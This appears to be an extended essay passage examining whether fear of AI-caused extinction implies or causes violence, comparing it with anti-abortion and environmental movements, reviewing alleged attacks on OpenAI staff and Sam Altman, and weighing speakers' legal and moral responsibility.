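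An observer learns much more from seeing a rare behaviour than from not seeing it. If 1 in 10,000 sincere believers and 1 in a million pretenders would attack someone, an observer who thought a person was 50% likely to be sincere would raise that estimate to 99% after an attack, but would barely change it if there were no attack.

### Better evidence of sincerity

To estimate r without assuming the answer, a critic would have to identify sincere believers by some sign other than violence and then count how many of them are violent. The best signs are sacrifices that believers make much more often than pretenders do.

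Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 illustrates how an action can be strong evidence of sincerity even when its absence is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose 1 in 20 sincere researchers in his position would resign over the danger, compared with 1 in 200 who only pretended to be worried. A listener who was 50% confident that a researcher was sincere should become about 91% confident if the researcher resigned, and 49% confident if he stayed. Hubinger's decision to keep his job at Anthropic is therefore very weak evidence that he is insincere. These rates are invented, and people also resign because they are tired or have a better offer, but few pretenders would give up a well-paid job for a story they didn't believe.

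Changing careers can also require sacrifice. Yoshua Bengio was already one of the most famous AI researchers when he turned his work towards AI safety. Moving into safety research was stronger evidence of sincerity when it offered little money or prestige than it is now that AI companies pay people to do it.

Some protesters have accepted physical hardship or arrest. In September 2025 people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. A year earlier, the campaign group Stop AI announced a sit-in at the entrance to OpenAI's office. Two of its organisers planned to return after each arrest until a court kept them in custody. They intended to plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Police later arrested several of the group's members. Stop AI put the probability that human-level AI would cause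 extinction above 99%, and it refused to work with any activist who had violent plans.

These people are about as good a sample of sincere believers as one could find, and they chose to risk jail without hurting anyone. nablatheta similarly observes that one group had consistently opposed violence even though another campaign had expelled its founders for being too extreme. This suggests that r is low among the most committed believers. The sample is small, though, and a group that turns away violent recruits will be more peaceful than believers in general.

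Some charges of inconsistency are fairer than the charge that believers haven't attacked anyone. A user called Zy mocked people who call attacks ineffective while paying AI companies $200 a month for their products. Cancelling a subscription is lawful and harmless, so it is more reasonable to expect sincere believers to do that than to commit arson. A subscriber could answer that one payment makes no difference, or that they need the product to study the danger. An executive who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more and keeps building AI has more to explain, because stopping would be a much more natural response to that belief than violence.

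Mowshowitz sometimes tells people he doubts they believe what they are saying, but he thinks saying so requires very strong evidence. He knows of nobody who falsely claims to fear extinction from AI. He also thinks most people who say they aren't worried are sincere.

### The same charge against opponents of abortion

Critics have long applied the sincerity test to people who think abortion is murder. In 1994 Paul Hill killed a doctor who performed abortions, and the doctor's escort, in Pensacola, Florida. Hill argued that people may defend an unborn child with any force they may use to defend a born one. The American religious journal First Things asked prominent opponents of abortion to respond, and published their answers that December as *Killing Abortionists* (Alvare, Arkes and colleagues, 1994).

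Nearly all of them rejected Hill's conclusion but still believed that abortion kills a child. Cardinal John O'Connor held that Christians may defend others but may not intend to kill, and asked where the violence would end, since a clinic's guards could lawfully shoot back. Richard Land, a Southern Baptist leader, thought violent resistance could be justified only if a government had lost its legitimacy and closed off every chance of reform. Nat Hentoff, a columnist, believed the killings had increased the number of abortions by bringing clinics more support from the state.

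Two contributors conceded much more to Hill. Bernard Nathanson, a doctor, thought lethal force would have been right if Hill had caught his victim beginning an abortion and had no other way to stop him. But he objected to Hill appointing himself judge and executioner while the courts and legislatures were still open. Hadley Arkes, a professor of jurisprudence, pointed out that reporters would not have called a band of Jews "religious zealots" for killing guards on their way to work at Auschwitz. He still gave weighty moral reasons for respecting even bad laws, and worried that discussing the question honestly might encourage more killings. People who were only pretending to believe that abortion kills children would have had little reason to make these damaging concessions.

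A reader complained in First Things' *March Letters* (1995) that the contributors were in no position to condemn Hill, because he was an extension of them. By contrast, David Klinghoffer, who also opposed abortion, argued in First Things' *Baby Talk* (1995) that if these passionate people believed "with a whole heart" that abortion was murder, they would be organising secret armed units. He was glad that they weren't, and inferred that they didn't mean "murder" or "children" literally and should stop using those words.

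Klinghoffer's best point was that his allies dropped the subject as soon as someone raised practical objections to violence. He had never heard any of them seriously compare the merits of persuasion and force. People who fear AI, by contrast, have published long discussions of whether violence would work, though some have left out the best arguments in its favour. Klinghoffer also imagined a theologian outside Auschwitz with a gun and a chance to free prisoners by shooting a couple of guards, and doubted that moral slogans would hold the theologian back. But that shooting would free people, and the prisoners had no court or legislature to protect them. Hill's critics disputed whether the same was true of killing doctors in Florida.

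The history of attacks on clinics allows a rough estimate of r. *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2010) counts more than 300 acts of extreme violence against American abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. Suppose ten million Americans sincerely thought abortion was murder during those years, and a different one of them carried out each attack. About 1 in 33,000 of these believers would then have turned violent. Klinghoffer could reply that most of the ten million didn't really believe it. But if peaceful people never count as sincere, the test only defines sincerity and gives no evidence about what anyone believes.

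Opponents of abortion can show that their belief is sincere without violence. *Are prolifers hypocritical?* (Blackshaw, Rodger and Colgrove, 2020) cites a finding that American Christians, who generally oppose abortion, are twice as likely as the general population to adopt. The protest group Operation Rescue organised blockades and never formally endorsed violence, although its slogan, "If you think abortion is murder, act like it", sounds like the sincerity test.

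Critics of the movement renewed the charge after an anti-abortion activist murdered George Tiller, another doctor, in 2009. *Pro-Life Killers* (Shlemon, 2015) reports that some supporters of abortion rights thought true believers would have condoned the murder, as they would condone force against a madman attacking a toddler. But Time's *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?*, which also defends abortion as a fundamental right, accepts that someone who thinks abortion is murder might reasonably oppose killing doctors on the grounds that America is not Nazi Germany.

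### Whether inconsistency matters

In *Prolife Hypocrisy*, Colgrove, Blackshaw and Rodger (2020) examine a range of similar charges, such as the complaint that people who value embryos should adopt more frozen ones. Each critic names something that opponents of abortion would do if they were consistent, observes that they don't do it and concludes that they are inconsistent. Colgrove, Blackshaw and Rodger reply that critics overlook differences among opponents of abortion, their other beliefs and the many ways of acting on a belief. They also point out that a hypocrite's belief may still be true.

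The sincerity test has the same structure. A person who believes AI extinction is likely might also believe that an attack would achieve nothing, or that murder is always wrong, and might act on the risk in other ways, such as resigning or lobbying for a treaty.

William Simkulet, another philosopher, objects that a person's other beliefs must justify their inaction, not merely explain it. He imagines Jack, who shares a room with a starving child and has a spare sandwich, but lets the child die because he prefers to raise awareness of hunger. In *Inconsistency arguments still do not matter* (2021), Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger answer that Jack's situation is more like being in a room with a hundred children in different kinds of danger when he can save only one. Simkulet had argued earlier that their objections threaten to undermine ethical inquiry, and in *The Moral Significance of Abortion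 Inconsistency Arguments* (2021) he maintains that the objections fail.

Simkulet has a point, because if any convenient extra belief could excuse any failure to act, nobody could learn about people's convictions from their behaviour. Joshua Shaw separately complained that the three had misrepresented the arguments they criticised. They denied this in *Why inconsistency arguments fail* (2022), but agreed that each argument needs examining on its merits.

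The sincerity test is much weaker than the complaint about Jack. His sandwich would certainly feed the child, giving it away would hurt nobody, and almost everyone thinks he should do it. An attack on an AI company would hurt people and might well increase the danger, and almost everyone thinks it would be wrong, so refusing to carry one out is poor evidence that someone is indifferent to the risk.

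Colgrove and his co-authors also think that a successful inconsistency argument might encourage millions of people to act in ways that the critic believes would make the world much worse. Someone persuaded by the sincerity test could become consistent by turning violent, which most critics would hate. That person could instead give up the forecast, but would do so without having learned anything new about AI.

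Still, hypocrisy matters more for AI than for abortion in one way, because many people who can't judge the technical arguments about AI rely on researchers' estimates. Few people base their view of abortion on how confident an expert is. If the researchers didn't believe their own numbers, the public would have less reason to worry. So listeners have good reason to care about sincerity, and to look for better evidence of it than whether someone has been violent.

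### Partial success and partial failure

People who oppose abortion and people who fear AI both argue that violence is futile, but the argument is weaker for abortion. In the First Things symposium, Frederica Mathewes-Green predicted that if someone shot one doctor, women would pay another, much as Yudkowsky expects other researchers to carry on if one leaves. Williams (2022), in *On anti-abortion violence*, answers that the supply of doctors is limited and that danger can deter people from the work. He adds that if isolated attacks fail because patients go elsewhere, a believer might conclude that more attacks are necessary, not that violence is wrong.

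Jacobson and Royer's findings partly support both of them. After an attack, abortion rates in the targeted counties fell by 8 to 9%, but rates in neighbouring counties rose, which suggests that many women travelled. Births among women in the targeted areas increased by about 1% seven to eleven months later. This increase accounted for only about a tenth of the fall in local abortions, and the attacks had no long-run effect on births. Jacobson and Royer conclude that the attackers ultimately failed to obstruct the market for abortions.

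But an opponent of abortion may count every procedure prevented as a life saved, even if nine out of ten of the others take place elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues similarly in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that if a lawful campaign gets a state to outlaw abortion and 1,000 fewer take place each year, an opponent will think the campaign has achieved something solid, whatever happens in other states.

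Stopping only some AI research, by contrast, saves nobody if the rest continues, unless people use the delay well. Someone who fears extinction can therefore reject violence on practical grounds more easily than an opponent of abortion, who has to rely more on moral constraints.

Williams doubts that those constraints are strong enough. He imagines a country with lightly guarded death camps for sedated young children, where every peaceful attempt to close the camps has failed. He thinks hardly anyone would forbid a resistance movement to use necessary and proportionate force. A rule strict enough to forbid all anti-abortion violence, such as a ban on breaking the law while elections continue, would also forbid rescuing the children, but a less strict rule would permit some anti-abortion violence.

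He is so confident that the violence is wrong that he rejects the strict view of the fetus's moral status, rather than concluding that opponents of abortion are lying. He argues that some moderate defences of abortion rights have the same problem. He can argue this way because he is rejecting a moral claim, whereas a high p(doom) is a forecast.

The comparison with abortion also counts against the sincerity test. Opponents of abortion have a stronger practical case for violence than people who fear AI, because they believe even a small reduction in abortions would save lives. Yet nearly all of them refuse violence. If some of the opponents who adopt children or risk arrest at blockades are sincere, then sincere people can refuse violence even when it seems to offer a direct benefit.

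### Climate change and animals

In 2007 the British novelist John Lanchester asked in the London Review of Books why climate activists had committed no acts of terrorism, although they felt as strongly about their cause as animal rights activists did about theirs. He wondered whether they were too nice, or whether "on some level" they couldn't quite believe in climate change. He was also strongly reluctant to think about the subject himself, as he remembered being about nuclear war, and he wasn't accusing the activists of lying.

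A person can honestly accept a forecast without fully absorbing what it means, and this probably happens with AI too. But reluctance to think about disaster would also discourage people from campaigning, resigning and going on hunger strike. Someone who does these things has at least partly overcome that reluctance, so their refusal to attack anyone needs another explanation.

Lanchester asked about a whole movement, where the absence of violence is stronger evidence than it is in a single person. If 1 in 10,000 sincere believers turned violent, a movement of 100,000 sincere believers would include about ten attackers, and the chance of it having none would be less than 1 in 20,000. A completely peaceful movement of that size would therefore be strong evidence that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but the members could still be sincere if the true rate were lower than 1 in 10,000.

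In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, Malm (2021) calls the absence of violence in the climate movement "Lanchester's paradox" and lists reasons to find it puzzling, including how much is at stake and how widely people understand the crisis. Another reason is that a sabotage campaign would work, which he admits is speculative because nobody had tried one against the devices that cause the most emissions. Malm doesn't doubt that climate activists believe what they say, but he thinks they should escalate to destroying property.

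Malm's own history is a good argument against the sincerity test. At the first annual UN climate summit, in Berlin in 1995, he and other protesters chained themselves to the gates, and they would rather have been arrested than throw a bottle or a stone. He changed his mind about tactics after annual carbon dioxide emissions had grown by some 60%. He presumably believed in climate change before he gave up on peaceful protest, so his earlier refusal of violence didn't show that his belief was insincere.

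Some environmentalists have turned to sabotage. Butler (2021), in *A Coal Mine for Every Wildfire*, recalls that the FBI blamed the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front for more than 600 criminal acts between 1996 and 2002, most of them arson. In 1998 the Earth Liberation Front burned a ski resort in Colorado to defend the local habitat of the lynx. Butler finds this cause oddly small compared with what climate activists fear today, including mass extinctions and the collapse of ecosystems. If people became more violent when they believed more was at stake, the climate movement should have been far more destructive than the Earth Liberation Front. People's beliefs about tactics and morality seem to matter more than the size of the disaster they expect.

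The same is true of the ethical vegans whom a LessWrong respondent compared with people who fear AI. Vegans rarely attack farmers, even though they can count each animal spared as a success. They show their sincerity by giving up meat, eggs and milk every day. People who fear superintelligence have no equally visible habit, which may be one reason critics propose such an extreme test.

The comparison with vegans and opponents of abortion is imperfect because their beliefs are partly moral. Someone who thinks abortion is murder thinks that people are doing a grave wrong. The belief that AI will probably kill everyone is a forecast, and a person could sincerely hold it but feel too hopeless to act. Inaction of any kind is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity for this belief than for a moral one.

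### Taunts

Some critics test believers' sincerity by daring them to bomb a data centre or admit that they are frauds. Mowshowitz thinks critics who use this kind of taunt are generally asking why someone who held the belief wouldn't do something that makes no sense.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that taunters expect to gain from violence, partly to warn young people who see themselves as humanity's defenders. He thinks some enthusiasts for faster AI development might even regard Altman as replaceable, since an attack on him would discredit their opponents while the industry carried on. A user called Teortaxes, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly described the dares as a bad-faith attempt "to elicit a desirable mistake". Yudkowsky acknowledges that other enthusiasts objected to the taunts, and he blames only a few individuals.

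He reads too much strategy into some of them. A critic who thinks every believer is a fraud expects nobody to accept the dare, so we can't tell from the taunt what that critic thinks an attack would achieve. But a critic who trusted the sincerity test would think that any sincere believer might turn violent, and would be taking a serious risk by daring a crowd of strangers to do it. People who make the dare casually either don't expect anyone to accept it or don't much mind if someone does. Either way, they aren't offering advice that would help someone prevent extinction.

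Yudkowsky also says that taunts can exploit a reasonable social rule. Societies punish movements that seem to gain from violence, because otherwise a leader could send assassins and then disown them. But if a movement suffers whenever anyone associated with it turns violent, its opponents have an incentive to provoke violence. He compares this to police who let looters join a march and then prevent the marchers from stopping them.

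Violence is also an unreliable way to prove sincerity. One commenter on his essay suggested that the person who attacked Altman's home may have wanted to signal conviction by accepting terrible personal consequences. The commenter noted that the public could just as easily conclude that the attacker, and everyone else who fears extinction, is violently insane. At most, the attack could show how strongly one person felt, and people would still have to examine the arguments to find out whether superintelligence is dangerous.

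## Whether the belief leads people to violence, and who is answerable

A belief can help to cause violence without giving anyone a good reason for it. John Hinckley, who was obsessed with the actress Jodie Foster and the film *Taxi Driver*, shot President Reagan in 1981 to impress her. The film may have helped to cause the shooting, but admiring it doesn't commit anyone to violence. Fear of extinction from AI could likewise push a few people towards violence, even if high estimates of the risk don't logically imply support for it. Two men who feared extinction have been accused of threatening or attacking people at OpenAI, and most of the argument about blame concerns them.

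### Sam Kirchner

Kirchner, who was 27 in 2025, founded Stop AI with Guido Reichstadter in 2024. Both men had been involved in PauseAI, but Holly Elmore, who runs its American sister organisation, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. Kirchner often said in public that he was committed to nonviolence, and his friends believed him. They also found him hot-headed and dogmatic, and said he talked often about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. He had other worries besides extinction, and once said that life would not be worth living if machines took over people's jobs and scientific discoveries.

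In November 2025 Kirchner quarrelled with other organisers about the wording of messages for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, whom the group had recently elected as its leader, says that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. According to Hall, Kirchner apologised the next morning but said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Kirchner then missed a court hearing about an earlier protest. His colleagues found his apartment unlocked and empty, and they alerted the police and several AI companies.

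On 21 November OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He’s Armed* describes an alleged threat to shoot employees. But Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes a statement in which Stop AI said it feared he might be a danger to himself or others and was "unaware of any specific threat". These accounts are hard to reconcile. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so by then nobody had been able to ask him about the allegations.

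If Kirchner's former colleagues are right, fear of extinction was probably part of his motive. But he had the same fear during the months he protested peacefully, so it can't be the whole explanation. According to Hall, Kirchner had become exasperated by the movement's slow progress and no longer thought nonviolence was working. He had also just fallen out with his friends over the direction of a group he had founded. He seems to have changed his mind about premise 3 of the five-premise argument, that no less harmful act would work as well, while his forecast stayed the same.

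### Daniel Moreno-Gama

Police arrested Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters on 10 April 2026, soon after the firebomb attack on Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama carried out the attack and then told security staff at the headquarters that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Villalobos had to show only probable cause for an arrest, a much lower standard than the proof a jury would need to convict.

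Villalobos also describes a three-part document that police reportedly found on Moreno-Gama. In the first part, he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman, in which he allegedly wrote that if Altman survived, he would take it as "a sign from the divine". If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he explained the attack at least partly by his fear of extinction, although the usual arguments about AI don't involve divine signs.

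In a passage that resembles the sincerity test, Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that since he was going to urge other people to kill, he had to "show that I am fully sincere in my message". But that message was a call for violence, and the forecast alone would not have required him to prove his sincerity. The passage doesn't show that he had read any of the posts taunting believers for being peaceful.

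Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts Of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists state charges including attempted murder, arson, and possession of a destructive device, and alleges that he intended to kill Altman and anyone else in the house. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property using explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes incendiary devices. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The same announcement notes that he is presumed innocent.

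Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were investigating whether somebody had helped him. If he had an accomplice, it would be harder to treat the attack as the work of one troubled person, but the investigation is not evidence that he had an accomplice.

At his first court appearance, his public defender said that he was in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him, according to Associated Press' *Suspect of OpenAI CEO's home attack was in 'mental health crisis'* (2026). The defence also said he is autistic, which would not in itself explain an attack. Newsday (2026) reported that in May his lawyer, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and that the judge granted her request for a mental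 health evaluation. By July Ward was describing his condition at the time of the attack as acute psychosis.

ABC7 San Francisco reported from the July hearing that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, a California scheme in which some defendants receive treatment instead of standing trial. The defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. No court had yet decided whether Moreno-Gama carried out the attack, what he intended or how far illness explained his actions.

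Mental illness would not rule out the influence of an attacker's beliefs. People who lose touch with reality often build delusions from ideas already around them, and someone who had spent months reading about AI extinction risk might build them from that. But the same person might have become violent over something else if they had never heard of AI.

### His links to activist groups

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI says he had no role in the organisation and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", which could mean anything from joining a march to committing a crime.

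Other things he wrote look more ominous in hindsight. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and described AI development as "a race to the grave". KRDO carried a CNN report that he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the head of an American health insurer. That remark is more disturbing than the one about midnight and hard to reconcile with Ward's description of a peaceful campaigner, though it doesn't show that he was planning a killing.

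He also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI, someone told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again. Discord banned him after the attack.

Critics could correctly say that these groups attracted a dangerous person, in the sense that he joined two open forums, but the groups gave him no support for violence. Kirchner's colleagues went further and reported a friend to the police. A City Journal piece accuses the anti-AI fringe of giving violent fixations "a moral rationale" but still credits Stop AI for raising the alarm.

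The refusals had a drawback, because members of a forum that bans talk of violence lose the chance to argue with the person who raises it. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because such organising can "give people something other than violence to do". Her suggestion is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar people inside and outside such groups.

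### Incidents that do not belong to the pattern

Reports of anti-AI violence sometimes include people who may never have thought about extinction. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note that read "no data centers". Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that cited the shooting as an example of violence by people who think they must stop an AI apocalypse by any means necessary. The article described the attacker as unknown, and the note mentioned only data centres, which many residents oppose because of their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills.

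A second incident near Altman's home, soon after the firebombing, also made the firebombing look like part of a campaign. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, described the incident at the time as a potential second attempt at violence. OpenAI said it was unrelated.

The distinction matters because hostility to AI is much more common than fear of extinction. The Wall Street Journal cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 70% of American adults expected AI to lead to job losses and 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. If someone attacks a data centre over a lost job, the attack is not evidence of how a high p(doom) affects people.

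### How rarely opinions turn into attacks

In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate radical opinions from radical actions and picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who think violence for it is justified, to a few who feel personally obliged to use violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and those who break the law, to terrorists. People can rise in one pyramid without rising in the other. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them, and note that some people join in violence for friends, status or excitement without holding radical opinions first.

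A high p(doom) does not put someone near the top of the opinion pyramid. To become an attacker, they would have to start approving of violence and then act on it. If 1% of people with high estimates came to approve of violence, and 1% of those acted, 1 in 10,000 would become violent. The first 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how a group can have a few attackers when nearly all its members reject violence.

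In *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (2014), the same two researchers suggested that many lone attackers are socially isolated people with a grievance and some psychological disorder, and that a smaller number are not disturbed but feel other people's suffering so strongly that they think they must personally do something about it. The defence's account of Moreno-Gama resembles the first description. Kirchner's friends, who say he was deeply afraid for his sister and for everyone else, describe something closer to the second. Neither man's case is well enough understood to classify, and most people who fit either description never hurt anyone.

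To find out whether the belief causes attacks, researchers would need to know how many attacks the same people would have committed without it:

extra attacks per year = number of believers × (yearly rate with the belief − yearly rate without it)

Suppose two million people think AI will probably kill everyone, and two of them attack someone each year. Suppose also that without this belief, only one of them a year would have attacked someone, over another cause. The belief then produces one extra attack a year, although 1,999,998 believers remain peaceful. A critic who said the belief causes violence and a believer who said practically no believers are violent would both be right.

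Nobody knows how often people who hold the belief would have turned to violence without it. Frightened or isolated young people may be especially drawn to predictions of the end of the world, in which case comparing believers with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of the belief. And with only two prominent cases, one of them an alleged threat, any estimate of the rate of violence would be very unreliable.

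Even a reliable estimate of how many believers turn violent would not show whether the belief logically implies support for violence. If half of them did, they might all be making the same mistake about what violence achieves. The inference could also be valid even if no believer turned violent, because people often fail to do what their beliefs imply. The number of attackers matters to police and to anyone deciding how to phrase a warning, but the argument's five premises have to be judged by other evidence.

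### What surveys would have to show

Surveys could detect a link earlier than crime figures, because many more people approve of violence than commit it. Researchers would need to ask people for their conditional and unconditional estimates of extinction and whether they approve of specific crimes against AI companies, then compare people of similar age, politics and mental health. Asking about AI in general would not be enough, since someone can hate the technology without fearing extinction from it.

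Such surveys easily overstate support for violence. Sean Westwood and three other political scientists found in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) that inattentive respondents and vague questions had greatly inflated earlier figures. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in the earlier research. Inattention also exaggerated the links between support for violence and other traits.

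An example shows how this could happen with p(doom). Suppose 950 of 1,000 respondents answer carefully. A tenth of them give a high estimate of extinction risk, and 1% approve of arson whatever their estimate. The other 50 click at random, so half of them report a high estimate and half approve of arson. About 11% of people with high estimates would then seem to approve of arson, compared with 2.4% of everyone else. A newspaper could report that fear of extinction makes people nearly five times as likely to support arson, even though the careful respondents' estimates had no connection to their views on arson.

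Approval also differs from sympathy with an accused person. In the comments on the Slashdot item, one user said that people should support Moreno-Gama and that paying his legal bills would "send a message". Another replied that political violence is evil. The first user may have feared extinction or simply disliked technology companies, and a survey that asked only whether people sympathised with the accused would not distinguish between these motives.

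### The dispute over blame

Krishnan's remark about "the logical outcome" left the causal claim vague. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI fears, makes the claim more carefully. She told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose, even if nobody explicitly calls for violence. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but thinks people like Elmore raise the stakes and should take responsibility for the consequences, especially for the most vulnerable listeners.

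Altman had the most reason to be angry, but his response was milder. Neither he nor OpenAI treated fear of AI as an offence. According to Lozano and Oyekanmi, Altman wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". In its statement, OpenAI called robust debate an important part of a healthy democracy and said there was no place for violence against anyone, whichever side they were on.

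PauseAI, quoted by The Verge, objected to commentators who had "seized on this incident" to portray the whole AI safety movement as dangerous. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, also told Goldman that it was easy to conflate groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He warns that ignoring people's concerns can itself fuel resentment, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

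Other people blame the industry. One Slashdot user suggested that AI executives shouldn't have issued dire warnings while claiming they had no choice but to keep building the technology. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames only activists. A warning from the head of an AI company may frighten people more than one from a protester, because the executive presumably knows the product and is still building it.

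People sometimes call this kind of influence stochastic terrorism, meaning public speech that makes an attack statistically likely, though nobody can predict who will carry it out. This can happen even when the effect on each reader is tiny. If a message raises each of 50 million readers' chance of attacking someone by 1 in 50 million, it leads to one extra attack on average. But by the same arithmetic, almost any widely read message about something terrible could qualify, including a news report of a massacre or a warning about a deadly medicine. Having a large audience and alarming news isn't enough to make a speaker a kind of terrorist.

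People who use the term usually mean speech that presents a person or group as an enemy, which is a more useful test. "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die" describes a danger and suggests a law, while "Sam Altman is murdering your children" names a person for a frightened listener to hate. Mowshowitz's advice that worried people should stop calling AI developers murderers fits this distinction, because they can follow it without changing their forecast.

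Abrams's call in Tech Policy Press for less apocalyptic language is harder to meet, because she objects to the sense of looming disaster itself. Someone who believes the risk is 90% can leave out insults but can't remove the sense of disaster without misleading people. They can still describe the danger as conditional, admit what they don't know and explain what listeners can lawfully do. Each of these also makes the warning more accurate, since few people who give high estimates think extinction will happen whatever anyone does.

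Yudkowsky answers the charge that his warnings incite violence mainly by telling the same audience, at length, why violence would fail. Mowshowitz condemns violence without exceptions and adds that readers should not "tolerate anyone who does" it. If speakers are answerable for how their words are likely to affect unstable listeners, their condemnations must count as well as their warnings. A listener who trusts Yudkowsky about AI is more likely to be persuaded by him than by a hostile critic that an attack would not help.

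### Legal and moral responsibility

In the United States, speech like Yudkowsky's is nowhere near criminal incitement. In the leading case, Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally about taking revenge on the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

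Later cases show how strict this test is. In Hess v. Indiana (1973), the Court protected an antiwar demonstrator who said the crowd would take the street later, because he was at most proposing a crime at some indefinite time. In NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), a civil rights leader had told boycott supporters that anyone who broke the boycott would have their neck broken. The Court refused to hold him liable for violence that happened weeks or months later. A book that argues for an international treaty meets no part of the test. A document urging people to kill AI executives would come much closer, though a court would still ask whether anyone was likely to act on it at once.

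The law gives speakers this much freedom partly because officials can't be trusted to decide which ideas are too dangerous to hear. Speech can therefore be legal and still be morally wrong. Someone who publishes a true story about a private person, knowing that the person's violent former partner is looking for them, may share moral responsibility for any violence that follows, even if no court would punish the publisher.

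Whether a speaker is to blame for violence depends on more than whether their words helped cause it. Suppose a nurse reveals that a surgeon has been operating while drunk and that several patients have died. A bereaved father then attacks the surgeon. The nurse's report helped cause the attack, and the nurse might have foreseen that some relative would be furious. But the report was true, patients needed to know, and the father made his own decision. The nurse would be partly to blame if the report had been careless or false, or if it had included the surgeon's address and a remark that somebody ought to do something.

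People who warn about extinction are like the nurse if they have examined the evidence honestly, though nobody can yet check their forecast the way a hospital can check a surgeon's record. Because of this uncertainty, they have a duty to be careful about the evidence and frank about its limits, and their critics have a duty to argue about AI itself. If the forecast is badly wrong, the warnings frighten people for nothing, which would be a serious objection even if nobody were ever violent.

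### People who insist that the belief requires violence

The same standard applies to people who make the inference. Weiss-Blatt worries about young, anxious listeners who already accept the forecast. A critic who tells them that any sincere believer would attack an AI company adds the claim that violence follows from the forecast, which is absent from Yudkowsky's warnings. When Krishnan calls the attack the logical outcome of a book's title, a believer who trusts his reasoning could conclude that the attacker understood the book better than its authors did.

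Critics can answer that they link high risk estimates to violence in order to discredit the forecast, and that they expect people to reject violence and therefore the forecast. Most listeners probably do. But someone already convinced of the forecast may accept the violence instead. Critics who hold Yudkowsky answerable for what his least stable readers do can't ignore how those readers might take the critics' own argument.

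Responsibility depends on how someone uses the argument. A philosopher who sets it out to find the false premise gives readers a reason to reject violence. A politician who asks how believers can avoid the conclusion at least invites an answer. Taunting a particular believer for cowardice is much worse, because it treats an attack as a test of character. United States law would normally protect even that taunt, since a dare sent to strangers is rarely both intended to cause an immediate crime and likely to cause one.

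There is no good evidence that anyone has attacked an AI company because of such a taunt, and little evidence about how much the warnings contributed to any attack. Critics who want to avoid encouraging an attack can say that the forecast is wrong and that it would not justify violence even if it were right.
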